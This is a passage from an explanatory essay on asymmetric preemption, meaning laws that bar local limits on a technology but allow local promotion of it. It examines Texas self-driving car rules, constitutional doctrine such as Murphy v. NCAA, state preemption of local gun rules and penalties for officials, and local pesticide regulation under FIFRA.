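# Asymmetric Preemption: Laws That Bar Local Limits on a Technology but Allow Its Promotion

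## What asymmetric preemption is and how the law allows it

Asymmetric preemption occurs when a higher level of government forbids lower levels to restrict a technology but leaves them free to subsidize or otherwise encourage it. American law has many examples because cities, states and the federal government often hold power over the same subject. Legislators have used versions of it for guns, pesticides, cell antennas, gig work and self-driving cars, and since 2025 members of Congress and the White House have tried to do the same for artificial intelligence.

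Texas lets its cities buy self-driving car services but not regulate the cars. In August 2018 the Arlington city council approved a one-year contract with Drive.ai, a self-driving car company, for three vans to carry people around the city's stadium district. The City of Arlington put the initial cost at $434,952, of which a federal grant would cover $343,000 and the city would pay the rest. But the council could not have required a safety driver in another company's self-driving cars, or held them to a lower speed than the surrounding traffic. A year earlier the Texas legislature had forbidden cities to "impose a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of such vehicles. A franchise is a city's permission to run a business on its streets, usually with conditions attached. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page tells residents that Texas cities cannot regulate the cars.

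Without that power, Austin's transportation staff collect incident reports from other city departments and 3-1-1 calls, post them on a public dashboard and pass safety problems on to the companies. Several of the companies have stayed in contact with the city. Nobody validates the reports, and the companies must send their collision data to a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A society's *safety capacity* is the information, staff, legal powers and liability rules it uses to find and reduce a technology's risks. Austin has the staff and some of the information, but the legislature has removed the legal power.

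### Floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's, whether federal over state or state over city and county. *The Law of Preemption* (Schweitzer 2011), a primer for state attorneys general, traces federal preemption to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes valid federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by including a clause that says so, and by one 2006 count it had done this in 355 statutes. Courts also find preemption without such a clause, for instance where a company cannot obey both laws or where a state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

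Floor preemption sets a minimum that lower governments may exceed but not weaken. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organization, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, under which states may make pollution standards tighter than the federal ones but not looser. Ceiling preemption sets a rule that lower governments may not make stricter. Glicksman and Levy (2007) observe in *A Collective Action Perspective on Ceiling Preemption by Federal Environmental Regulation* that a ceiling "might leave the states free to enact less restrictive regulation". A federal law that takes over a whole field sets both a floor and a ceiling. Asymmetric preemption limits how far lower governments may restrict a technology but not how much they may help it, whether through looser rules, contracts, subsidies or invitations. In Texas, a city may add nothing to the state's requirements for self-driving cars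 but may spend what it likes on attracting them.

Asymmetric preemption of the Texas sort stops cities only from being too strict, but some legal writers use the same adjective for the opposite arrangement. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholar/Authors Discuss Their New Books on Federal Preemption*, the law professor Thomas McGarity praises floor preemption, which stops states only from being too lax, as "this asymmetrical approach".

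The law professor William Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argued that regulatory floors and ceilings differ in kind. Under a floor, a federal agency sets a minimum, and other institutions can still address the same risk. A state can demand more, and a jury in an injury case can decide that meeting the minimum was not careful enough. Under a ceiling, one institution decides for everybody, which is why Buzbee prefers the name "unitary federal choice". That institution may have poor information, the industry may have captured it, or it may never revise an old rule. Because nobody else can try a different rule and produce the experience that shows the old one to be wrong, the rule tends to stay unchanged. Buzbee also told the Center for Progressive Reform that when federal law blocks lawsuits, information that litigation often brings out no longer appears.

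Companies want ceilings because they can plan around a single rule. Verchick and Mendelson (2009), in *Preemption and Theories of Federalism*, find this argument most persuasive for design requirements such as air bags, where a manufacturer might otherwise have to retool its assembly line for different states. They add that a national rule can address pollution that crosses state lines and stop a "race to the bottom" in which states loosen their standards to attract business. But those two advantages are reasons for a floor. The case for a ceiling that still allows promotion assumes that lower governments err mainly by restricting too much and seldom by courting business too eagerly.

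Richard Revesz holds that states will probably choose the environmental standards that are best for their citizens overall, while Kirsten Engel holds that politicians relax standards too far to show voters they are doing everything possible to attract a new employer. Verchick and Mendelson, who describe the dispute, find Engel's side persuasive. Neither view gives much support to a ceiling, because Revesz sees nothing to correct and Engel thinks standards are already too lax. A better argument is that one state's rule for a product sold nationwide can affect customers elsewhere who had no vote on it. This argument is strong for rules on product design but much weaker for rules on where and how people may use the product in one town. Buzbee (2008), in *Federal Floors, Ceilings, and the Benefits of Federalism's Institutional Diversity*, accepts that ceilings are sometimes appropriate.

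Buzbee's ceiling includes a rule, but a higher government can also displace lower rules without replacing them, which legal writers sometimes call null preemption. A rule that replaces the displaced ones is called a *substitute standard*. Without one, the problem is worse than a rule that can't change, because no official is responsible for enforcing a rule or gathering the facts to write one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) raised this objection to the House of Representatives' 2025 proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, warning of a "regulatory vacuum".

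### States over cities, Congress over states

A city has the powers that its state gives it, and the legislature can generally take them back, subject to any protection for local self-government ("home rule") in the state's constitution. Texas legislators could therefore directly forbid cities to regulate, without having to base the ban on the rights of car companies. They could also have told cities what to enact.

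Congress has no such power over the states. The powers the Constitution gives it do not include giving orders to state governments. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle, known as the anti-commandeering doctrine, in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). The case concerned the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992, which did the opposite of the Texas law. It forbade most states to authorize, license or promote sports betting but left them free to prohibit it. New Jersey repealed part of its betting ban in 2014, and the sports leagues sued. The Court held that Congress may not tell a state legislature which laws to keep, just as it may not tell one which laws to pass.

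The justices then explained that for a provision to be valid preemption rather than such an order, Congress must be using a power that the Constitution gives it, and the provision must regulate private actors, by restricting them or by giving them a right. The 1992 provision neither restricted private actors nor gave them a right. Someone who opened a betting business without state authorization would not have violated it. A provision can still be valid preemption if it is worded as an order to the states. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is worded this way, forbidding states to enact or enforce laws on airline rates, routes or services. The Court treats it as preemption because in substance it gives airlines a federal right to do business free of such laws.

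Whether Congress must enact some rules of its own along with the right is unsettled. *Moratoria After Murphy*, by the Yale law student Jared Riggs, argues that it need not, though it calls a broad ban on state AI rules without a federal standard a bad idea. The opposing reading relies on *Murphy*, where the Court described every form of preemption as resting on a federal law that "regulates the conduct of private actors" and the airlines' freedom as subject to federal constraints. Riggs answers that a right can exist without a regulator. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts without setting up a scheme for making them. Courts also strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily even where Congress has passed no law, as the Supreme Court did with an Illinois rule on truck mudflaps. And if Congress repealed the federal duties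 in a valid preemption law but kept the clause that displaces state rules, it is hard to see how the repeal would turn that clause into an order to the states.

Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy* is more doubtful about an AI moratorium and reads the same cases as showing a deepening commitment to the states' reserved powers. Riggs's reading of the doctrine seems stronger. But Riggs also concedes that Congress usually supplies its own rules when it preempts state law, so the lack of a Supreme Court decision against a ban without such rules is weaker evidence than it sounds.

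If Riggs is right, *Murphy* makes it easier for Congress to stop states from restricting an activity than from permitting it. Congress can block restrictions by giving private parties a right to be free of state rules, which takes one sentence of statute and no federal staff. But it cannot make states keep their own prohibitions or make state officers enforce a federal one, so to counter state permission it has to ban the activity itself and enforce the ban, as it does with marijuana.

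Congress has two softer tools. It can let states choose between running a program that meets federal standards and letting a federal agency run one, as it did for surface coal mining. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018), suggested that Congress could return to regulating sports betting this way, with a federal ban that exempts state programs meeting federal minimum standards. Congress can also attach conditions to funding. States may decline the money, and Epstein Becker Green explains that under *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) the conditions are invalid if a state has no real choice but to accept them. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that in 2025 the House chose a direct ban on state AI rules, while a Senate committee chose a condition on funding.

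### Why promotion survives

Arlington's contract was lawful for several reasons, and other laws of this type rely on one or more of them.

The plainest legal basis for asymmetric preemption is the text of the statute. Texas legislators barred cities from imposing a "franchise or other regulation", and a council that hires a company imposes nothing on it. The exact words matter even more in federal laws, because courts start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace state law, particularly on health and safety. Schweitzer's example is *Altria Group v. Good* (2008). Congress had barred state requirements "based on smoking and health" in cigarette advertising, but five of the nine justices held that smokers could still sue under a Maine law against deceptive practices over the claims made for "light" cigarettes. A judge who reads a ban on "regulating" that narrowly is unlikely to extend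 it to a grant or a tax break.

Drafters can also protect promotion outright with a *savings clause*, a provision listing the lower-level laws that preemption leaves in force. The House's 2025 AI proposal included one for state laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or help its deployment, according to the R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* concluded that Utah's *regulatory sandbox*, a program that suspends some rules for approved firms while they test a product under supervision, would have survived preemption.

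Under the *proprietary exception*, a government may set terms as owner, buyer or employer even where it may not regulate. Arlington's vans were to stay inside a fixed area, go no faster than 35 miles per hour and begin with safety operators on board. Any customer, including a city, can ask for terms like these. In *Murphy*, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that barring states from commercial activities open to private parties would have been "unusual". But Congress may regulate an activity that both states and private parties engage in, as long as it treats them evenhandedly, and a state can bar its cities from a line of business altogether, as some have done with municipal broadband.

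The control a city has as a buyer also lasts only as long as the purchase, because a city that stops paying has no contract in which to write a speed limit. Arlington followed the Drive.ai vans with a service called RAPID, which began in 2021 and used May Mobility vehicles. A $1.7 million federal grant paid for the first year and a regional council of governments added about $4.5 million for two more, according to the City of Arlington's *FY24 Adopted Budget*; the city put in $250,000 to cover the gap between the two. The service ended on May 30, 2025, according to *RAPID On-Demand AV Pilot Ends After Success in Arlington* (Schrock, 2025). May Mobility planned to continue operating in the city with Uber and without taxpayer money, according to KERA News (2025).

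Finally, a subsidy is spending and creates no duty that a company could resist. Federal preemption works by giving private parties a right that defeats a contrary state rule, and a payment takes no right away from the company that receives it. That company would otherwise have had the most reason to sue.

### Five questions to ask of each case

Laws that share the label "asymmetric preemption" still differ. Five questions identify the differences, and the Texas law on self-driving cars serves as an example.

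1. What may lower governments no longer do? Texas cities may not impose any regulation related to the operation of automated vehicles. Some laws reach less far, covering a single subject such as price or design, and others reach lawsuits as well as ordinances.

2. What may they still do? Texas cities may buy rides, spend grants and invite companies in. They may also collect information, as Austin does, although no company has to give them any.

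3. What replaces the displaced rules? From 2017 Texas asked for little more than it asks of any car: insurance, registration, obedience to traffic law, a recording device and compliance with federal standards. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) added a state permit for companies that carry passengers or goods without a human driver. An applicant supplies its own written statement that its vehicles meet the state's list of requirements, along with confirmation that it has given the state police agency a plan for emergency crews, and the Department of Motor Vehicles must approve an application that complies. The permit never expires. The department can suspend it if a vehicle endangers the public, after notice and time to fix the fault. If the company asks for a hearing and the state does not hold one within 60 days of the final decision, the permit comes back automatically.

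4. What happens to liability? Where officials cannot set rules in advance, the chance of a lawsuit may be the main pressure left on a company to be careful. Texas requires liability coverage or self-insurance, which would make little sense if injured people had no claim. Congress often writes a savings clause for the purpose; Duke University (2022) describes a type under which obeying the federal statute does not excuse a person from liability under state law. Such clauses can fail. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Schweitzer recounts, the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without air bags despite a savings clause, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* notes that the Court has found state law preempted where it conflicts with a goal of setting a regulatory ceiling,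 so a court may find a ceiling that no clause spells out.

5. What does defiance cost? The Texas provisions on automated vehicles set no penalty for a city that ignores them, so the likely result is a court order voiding the ordinance. Elsewhere legislators have added fines, lawsuits or removal from office for the local officials responsible, which is known as *punitive preemption*. A council member who risks only a void ordinance can afford to test where the line lies. One who risks a personal fine may stay well back from it, and give up rules that the state never displaced.

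## Firearms: state bans on local gun rules

In 1981 Morton Grove, a suburb of Chicago, banned handguns, and the ban survived a challenge under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a lobby for gun owners, worried that other towns would copy it. Fighting each ordinance separately would have been slow, so the NRA asked state legislatures to take away local governments' power to regulate guns. At the time, seven states expressly limited local gun rules. Twenty-five years later more than forty did, and Pagán, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Population, demographic and socioeconomic characteristics associated with state preemption laws*, counted 45 in 2018. Connecticut, Hawaii, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are the exceptions.

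The 45 laws differ widely in scope. Nebraska's covered only the state's concealed handgun permits until 2023, when the legislature also barred local rules on the ownership, storage and sale of guns. California bars local rules on a few subjects, such as gun registration, and leaves cities considerable room on the rest. Pennsylvania and Florida bar almost all local gun rules. Legislatures have often displaced local rules on subjects the state itself does not regulate, leaving no state standard in their place. In theory a state could use such a law to stop towns from loosening gun rules, but Macinko, Silver and colleagues observe in *The diffusion of punitive firearm preemption laws across US states* that states have almost always used these laws against local restrictions.

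In *McDonald v. Chicago* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment binds states and cities, which ended handgun bans like Morton Grove's. The threat of such bans had started the campaign for state preemption, yet nearly all the laws that punish local officials for passing gun rules took effect after the decision.

### Penalties for local officials

Florida took over "the whole field of regulation of firearms and ammunition" by statute in 1987. Local governments can still zone gun shops like any other shop, set rules for police weapons, and regulate what their employees may carry at work. Okaloosa County once banned guns, trampolines and bounce houses from its beaches and parks. It had to lift the gun ban but kept the others, according to *Local Authority to Regulate Firearms*, a summary by the gun control group Giffords.

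Until 2011, a Florida city that passed a void gun ordinance risked little beyond losing the ordinance and paying its own legal costs. That year the legislature added penalties. The current law, the Florida Legislature's *Field of regulation of firearms and ammunition preempted* (2025), requires a court that finds a "knowing and willful" violation to fine the responsible official up to $5,000. The city generally may not pay for the official's defense or refund the fine, and the governor may remove the official from office. People harmed by the rule can sue the local government, as can organizations whose members it harms, which gives the NRA standing. A winning plaintiff collects legal fees and damages of up to $100,000. If the city repeals the ordinance after a suit has begun, the plaintiff still counts as the winner.

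In February 2018 a gunman killed seventeen people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Coral Gables, a city near Miami, responded with a proposal to ban assault rifles. A month later its officials dropped the proposal, citing penalties and costs that might have reached millions of dollars. Because the city never passed the ordinance, no court ruled on it.

The legislature added the fines after many lawsuits against local governments over ordinances that the 1987 law had already displaced, according to *Florida Supreme Court Upholds Penalty Provision in State Preemption Statute* (2023), an article from NRA-ILA, the NRA's lobbying arm. The best argument for punitive preemption is that without penalties, a city can pass void ordinances at no risk, and gun owners have to find out that the ordinances are void and pay a lawyer to prove it. But the penalties also reach cases where the line is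 unclear. For instance, Florida's constitution lets each county require background checks and a short waiting period for gun sales, yet the cities and counties that challenged the penalties had to ask a judge whether counties could pass ordinances to enforce those requirements. The judge ruled that they could.

Thirty cities, three counties and more than seventy elected officials challenged Florida's penalties for local gun rules. They sued without first passing any of the ordinances they wanted, which suggests that the penalties deterred them. They argued that legislators, including local ones, are immune from suits over the laws they vote for. A trial judge agreed, but an appeals court reversed, and the Florida Supreme Court upheld the penalties in *Fried v. State of Florida* (2023). The justices reasoned that local officials' immunity comes from judge-made law, which the legislature may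 override by statute, and that cities and counties are "creatures of the State without any independent sovereignty". Only the penalty of removal from office is in doubt. The trial judge ruled against that clause and the state did not appeal that part of the ruling, but the clause is still in the 2025 code.

By 2021 fifteen states had laws that punish local governments or officials for adopting gun rules that the state bars. Macinko and colleagues found that thirteen of the laws took effect between 2011 and 2017, and that a state's odds of adopting one were about four times as high if a neighboring state already had one. Eleven of the laws let individuals or membership organizations sue local governments, and four let them sue local officials. Two states provide for removing officials from office. Kentucky added criminal liability for local officials in 2012, and since 2016 Arizona has cut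 off state aid to cities that keep an ordinance in conflict with state law.

By contrast, Pennsylvania's preemption statute carries no fines, and Philadelphia's council kept passing gun ordinances, many of which would take effect only with the state legislature's permission. Officials there could at least debate and draft rules, sue the state over them, and estimate the harm the state ban had done.

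### Repeal in Colorado, a veto in Georgia

In March 2021 a Colorado judge struck down Boulder's ban on assault weapons because state law did not allow it. Ten days later a gunman killed ten people at a Boulder supermarket. That year Colorado became the first state to repeal its preemption law broadly, declaring guns "a matter of state and local concern". State senator Jerry Sonnenberg, who voted against the repeal, told Stateline that a person with a legal concealed gun could become a criminal by driving into the next county (*Colorado Allows Tougher Local Gun Laws; Other States May Follow*, 2021).

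The objection to a patchwork of local rules is serious, since people carry guns from town to town. Colorado's legislators partly addressed it when they repealed the state's ban on local gun rules. They still barred local limits on carrying guns in private vehicles, and they allowed criminal penalties under local gun ordinances only for people who knew, or reasonably should have known, that they were breaking the rule. Differing local rules do much less harm to people who stay in one place, such as gun dealers or parents storing a pistol at home. After the repeal, Boulder council member Rachel Friend told Stateline that she would work with neighboring towns on a regional approach, and in 2022 Boulder, Louisville and Superior all passed new gun ordinances.

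In a doctoral thesis, Davis (2025) examined proposed and enacted state bills on local gun rules and found that most came from Republicans and either widened preemption or added penalties. A minority came from Democrats and sought to give local governments more power.

The most recent example is from Georgia. In 2024 Savannah's council voted unanimously to make it an offense to leave a gun in an unlocked car, with a fine of up to $1,000 and up to 30 days in jail. State legislators responded with *Senate Bill 204*, which would have added "storage" to the list of things that cities may not regulate and raised the minimum damages for a gun owner who suffered a loss under a forbidden local rule from $100 to $25,000. The bill passed the state senate 32 to 21 in January 2026, two months after a county judge ruled Savannah's ordinance unconstitutional (Rough Draft Atlanta, 2026).

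Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill, objecting in *Veto Messages and Signing Statements* (Kemp, 2026) that it would let people sue police officers who had no say in passing the ordinance. But he wrote that he "wholeheartedly" supported higher penalties for the leaders who enact such rules. Gun-control groups celebrated, although the veto gives them little protection. *Advocates for gun safety measures cheer Georgia governor's veto* (Williams, 2026) reported that the bill's sponsor in the state house might revive it without the part Kemp disliked. Meanwhile, a gun owner continued to sue Savannah, with the state attorney general's support, on the ground that existing law already forbids the ordinance.

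Savannah's mayor, Van Johnson, credits the ordinance with halving reported gun thefts in the city between 2024 and 2025. A comparison of two years in one city cannot separate the ordinance's effect from a general fall in theft. Other cities could check the result by trying the same rule, if their states allowed it.

### Towns that require guns

Georgia's statute is a clear example of asymmetric preemption in gun law. The Georgia General Assembly's *Legislative findings; preemption of local regulation and lawsuits; exceptions* (2024) forbids cities and counties to "regulate in any manner" gun shows, gun dealers, or the possession, carrying, sale or registration of guns. It allows them to set rules for their own employees and limit the firing of guns within their borders, and it does not stop them "from requiring the ownership of guns by heads of households".

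The clause protects towns like Kennesaw, a suburb of Atlanta. In 1982, in response to Morton Grove's ban, Kennesaw's council ordered every head of household to keep a gun and ammunition, but exempted conscientious and religious objectors, among others. The town of Nelson passed a similar ordinance in 2013. Neither town enforces its rule, according to *A vote tells residents they must own guns*, an opinion column in Georgia's Houston Home Journal that is sympathetic to gun ownership. Kennesaw's ordinance therefore probably has little effect on the number of guns there.

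In 1998 the city of Columbus proposed a gun ordinance, and the Georgia Attorney General's Office (1998) compared it with the exceptions in the state's preemption statute. The ordinance fit none of them because it was not limited to city employees, did not require residents to own guns and did not regulate the firing of guns. If Senate Bill 204 had become law, it would have kept the clause on household ownership, and a Georgia city could have ordered its residents to own a gun but not to lock it up in a parked car.

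The clause also weakens the argument from uniformity. A legislature that wanted the same gun law in every town would have no reason to exempt household mandates, since such mandates change a family's legal duties when it moves a few miles. Florida's statute fits that argument better because it voids every local ordinance that regulates firearms, presumably including a mandate like Kennesaw's. South Dakota's law is asymmetric through its wording alone, because it bars only local ordinances that restrict, prohibit, tax or license guns.

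### Lawsuits against gun makers

The Georgia statute covers lawsuits as well as ordinances. Only the state may sue gun makers or dealers over the lawful design, marketing or sale of guns to the public. A city may still sue for breach of contract or warranty on guns it bought, a narrow form of the proprietary exception. Atlanta sued a group of manufacturers, but in 2002 the Georgia Court of Appeals ordered the case dismissed under an earlier version of the statute, according to Giffords' *Local Authority to Regulate Firearms in Georgia*.

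In 2005 Congress passed a similar law for the whole country, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars suits in state and federal courts against gun makers and dealers for harm caused by other people's criminal misuse of guns. Injured people can still sue if the gun was defective, if a dealer supplied a buyer who was likely to misuse it, or if a company caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on the sale or marketing of guns. Families of victims of the Sandy Hook Elementary School shooting in Connecticut used the last exception to sue Remington, which made the rifle, and its insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. But the exception is narrow, and in 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to use it against Smith & Wesson over guns that traffickers had carried across the border.

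Congress removed much of the liability pressure on gun design without setting a general federal safety standard in its place. In most industries, a federal safety agency would partly make up for that loss, but Congress has kept guns outside the authority of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which sets safety standards for most household goods.

### Where gun makers settle

States also compete to attract the gun industry. In 2014 Remington, which had made guns in Ilion, New York, for nearly two centuries, announced a large new plant in Huntsville, Alabama. State and local governments offered incentives worth about $70 million in return for a promise of roughly 2,000 jobs. Remington filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and 2020, and the Huntsville plant closed. The company that bought the Remington gun business later moved its headquarters to LaGrange, Georgia, and shut the Ilion factory in 2024.

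Smith & Wesson announced in 2021 that it would move its headquarters from Springfield, Massachusetts, to Maryville, Tennessee. The company blamed a bill in the Massachusetts legislature that would have stopped it from making certain guns there for sale to civilians.

Both companies left states without a preemption statute for states that have one. Liu, Siegel and Sen (2022), in *Association of State-Level Firearm-Related Deaths With Firearm Laws in Neighboring States*, note that states with strict gun laws have fewer gun factories. But a ban on local ordinances probably didn't attract either company. Smith & Wesson was objecting to a state bill on manufacturing, and much of the South also has cheaper land and lower wages and taxes. Huntsville's experience suggests that a subsidy can attract a factory without keeping it. A factory's location also has little effect on who faces the risk, because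 a gun made in Maryville can end up almost anywhere in the country. The jobs do move with the factory, and they give the new state an employer and a group of voters who care about the next gun bill.

### What the studies measured

The best evidence on gun laws concerns state laws. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart, et al. 2024) uses data on gun deaths in all fifty states through 2019 to estimate how a state's death rate changed in the five years after it adopted or dropped a policy. The ten policies studied include background checks, waiting periods, minimum ages, storage rules that keep guns from children, and laws that make it easier to carry a concealed gun. Individual policies had small and uncertain effects. The strongest result for a single policy was a 6 percent fall in gun deaths after states adopted the storage rules. The most restrictive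 combination of policies was associated with 20 percent fewer gun deaths than the most permissive (95 percent credible interval, 4 to 33 percent). That difference would have meant about 70,000 fewer deaths between 2010 and 2020. The model adjusts for 28 state characteristics, but a factor it leaves out could both change laws and reduce deaths.

A study of children had similar results. *Firearm Laws and Pediatric Mortality in the US* (Faust et al., 2025) sorted states into three groups by the strictness of their gun laws and compared child gun deaths from 2011 to 2023 with the number expected from earlier trends. There were about 6,000 more deaths than expected in the most permissive group, about 1,400 more in the middle group, and slightly fewer in the strict group. This design is weaker than one that follows each change of law, because permissive and strict states also differ in gun ownership,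 poverty and many other ways.

Neither study isolates the effect of letting cities make their own rules. *State Gun Laws and Firearm-Related Homicides and Suicides, 2017-2022* (Cornell, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It compares county death rates in 2022 with the scores Giffords gives each state in ten categories of gun law, including local authority to regulate, controlling for income, race and other factors. Stronger local authority was associated with fewer gun deaths overall (a coefficient of −0.086, against −0.282 for the total score) and fewer suicides (−0.112). For homicides the coefficient was −0.001, indistinguishable from zero.

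These figures are weak evidence that local power saves lives. The study is cross-sectional, gives every county in a state the same score, and tests each category in a separate model because the scores are correlated. The coefficient for local authority may therefore reflect other strict laws in the same states. The pattern is also odd if city ordinances caused it, since one would expect them to affect street violence at least as much as suicide. Causation may run in other directions too. Pagán and colleagues found that states with more gun deaths were more likely to bar local rules, which could mean that states where many people own guns have both.

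Research on the ordinances themselves is less encouraging for cities. Spilde used data on local gun ordinances from 2008 to 2019, detected no effect, and ruled out changes of more than 1 percent. This is compatible with a 20 percent difference between states, although the two findings may seem to conflict.

A town's limit on gun sales ends at the town line, so buyers can drive to the next town, while a statewide limit forces them to go much farther. States have the same problem, since guns that police recover from crimes in strict states often come from permissive ones. Liu and colleagues used the distances between 48 states to estimate how one state's laws relate to gun deaths in the others. They found that laws requiring a permit to buy any gun were associated with fewer gun deaths both in the states that had them and in other states. The direction of this association is plausible, but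 its size is not. Their model implies that if every state had such a law, there would be 12.4 fewer gun deaths per 100,000 people than if none did, and the actual rate over those years averaged only 10.8.

The other reason is that most states prohibit the strictest local rules, so researchers mostly observe mild ones, or ones in states whose own laws are already strict, where a local rule adds little. A null result for those ordinances is good evidence about similar rules, but it does not show what a ban on assault rifles in Coral Gables would have done, because the city never had one.

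Philadelphia used a model to estimate how many gun deaths local laws might have prevented. For *Challenging Pennsylvania's Firearm Preemption Law as a Public Health Danger* (2024), city epidemiologists used data from all fifty states to relate the number of gun laws to the rate of gun deaths. Lawyers and law students then identified 26 ordinances that the city could have enforced between 2001 and 2020 if the state had not barred them. The model predicted that these ordinances would have reduced deaths by 541 over the period, or 1.8 per 100,000 residents a year. The estimate assumes that the council would have passed the same ordinances without preemption and that none would have fallen to a legal challenge. A bigger weakness is that the model was built from state laws and counts a city ordinance as equal to a state law, even though Philadelphia residents can buy guns in the suburbs. The 541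 deaths are better read as a guess at what 26 more state laws might have prevented. The city used the estimate in its campaign against the preemption statute, and in 2024 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected the city's constitutional challenge.

Borders matter much less for rules about what people do with guns in a particular place, such as carrying them in a park or leaving them in a car. The state evidence on these rules is also more favorable to cities. Schell and colleagues found that restrictions on use and storage were associated with a 20 percent reduction in gun homicides, while restrictions on buying and possessing guns were associated with no reduction. Only a state can write some of the use and storage restrictions, such as the limits on self-defense claims, but a city could write others. Savannah's rule on unlocked cars is one of the few such experiments under way in a state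 that bars most local gun laws.

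## Pesticides: state bans on local rules and federal control of labels

Unlike guns, pesticides must pass a federal safety review before they go on sale. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examines the maker's safety data, approves the label and registers the product, which licenses it for sale. States that bar towns from regulating pesticides can therefore cite the federal review as a substitute for local rules.

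### A town's permit rule

In 1985 Casey, a Wisconsin town of 400 to 500 people, adopted an ordinance requiring a permit to spray pesticides on public land, on private land open to the public, or from the air on any land. Applications were due at least 60 days before spraying. The town board could refuse a permit or attach conditions to protect residents' health, and any resident could ask for a hearing. Permit holders had to post signs announcing the spraying and any safe reentry time listed on the label. Violators faced fines of up to $5,000. Ralph Mortier applied to spray part of his land from the air. The board allowed only ground spraying, and only on some of that land, so Mortier sued, joined by a coalition of pesticide users.

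Mortier argued that the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) left towns no role because the clause allowing "a State" to regulate the sale or use of pesticides does not mention towns. The Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed, 4 to 3. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed without dissent in *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991). It reasoned that silence about towns was not the clear statement courts look for before finding preemption. A town is also part of its state, so each state could decide how much of its power to share.

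The justices also wrote that EPA registration is not a general approval to spray anywhere regardless of "regional and local factors like climate, population, geography, and water supply". The U.S. Justice Department's *Brief For The United States As Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners*, which presented EPA's views, argued that FIFRA does not preempt local rules on pesticide use. Mortier had warned that thousands of contradictory ordinances could let gypsy moths escape control. The justices replied that Congress was free to act on that fear but had not yet done so.

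### The model bill

The decision left the matter to the states. The pesticide industry worried about the number of possible rulemakers, since the country had about 83,000 units of local government (Rutrick, 1993, *Local Pesticide Regulation Since Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier*). An industry coalition lobbied state legislatures with a model bill, and about 43 states now bar local pesticide rules. Wisconsin is one of them, so Casey lost the power that the decision had upheld.

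The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and companies, publishes a version of the bill, the *State Pesticide Preemption Act* (1995). Its one operative sentence bars cities, towns and counties from adopting or keeping any ordinance or rule "regarding pesticide sale or use". The examples listed include registration, notification of use, advertising, storage, transportation, disposal, the training of applicators and product composition. ALEC's board approved the text again in 2013 and 2017.

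This sentence would void both Casey's permit rules and its placard rules. The ban on notice rules is the hardest part to defend on grounds of expertise, because requiring a placard does not contradict EPA's toxicology. A placard lets neighbors decide when to close the windows or keep a child indoors. ALEC's summary gives the safety of the food supply as the bill's purpose, but the bill applies equally to lawns and playgrounds. It also includes a finding that local regulation "does not materially assist" in achieving safe and sound pesticide regulation. The bill gives state agencies no new duties, such as setting buffers around schools or hearing towns' requests for them, and relies on existing EPA and state requirements.

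The model bill has no clause on a town's own land or budget, so the town's remaining powers there must be inferred from the wording. Under the proprietary exception, a town acting as a landowner can probably tell its parks crew to stop spraying or to spray more. A formal "rule" to that effect might conflict with the text, so an instruction to staff would be safer. The town can also hire a plane to spray for mosquitoes or help farmers pay for weed control, because spending money is not an ordinance about pesticide use. It could probably also keep ordering owners to clear noxious weeds, since such an order need not mention pesticides, even though buying one may be the cheapest way to comply.

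The bill is asymmetric in practice, although it would void local rules that encourage spraying as well as those that limit it. A town can pay for more spraying, but it can only try persuasion to reduce spraying on private land.

Maryland did not pass such a law, and in 2015 Montgomery County, outside Washington, restricted the use of many pesticides on private lawns. The ordinance exempts farms, and a state appeals court upheld it in 2019. In the 1980s, a federal court had struck down an earlier county pesticide ordinance on a theory that the U.S. Supreme Court later rejected in *Mortier*.

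### What states may do, and the label

FIFRA treats state rules on pesticide use differently from state rules on labels. It sets minimum restrictions on sale and use, so a state may be stricter than EPA, and may ban a product that EPA has registered, but may not allow what federal law forbids. A state may also register extra uses of a product to meet "special local needs", unless EPA has already refused them. Congress thus accepted that conditions in one state can justify more spraying or less, but the model bill does not apply that reasoning to smaller areas, such as a suburb or a river valley.

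Under FIFRA, states may not impose pesticide labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The usual argument for a single national rule on product design applies equally to a label's wording and type size. It is difficult to say whether a jury imposes a labeling requirement when it awards damages for a missing warning.

That question came up in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005). In 2000 Dow began selling a weedkiller called Strongarm, with a label recommending it wherever peanuts are grown. Twenty-nine Texas farmers who used it on alkaline soil said it stunted their peanuts and failed to kill the weeds. Before the next season Dow obtained a new label for Texas, Oklahoma and New Mexico that warned against use on such soil. EPA had never checked the original recommendation. In 1978 Congress had let the agency stop reviewing whether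 pesticides work so it could focus on health and the environment.

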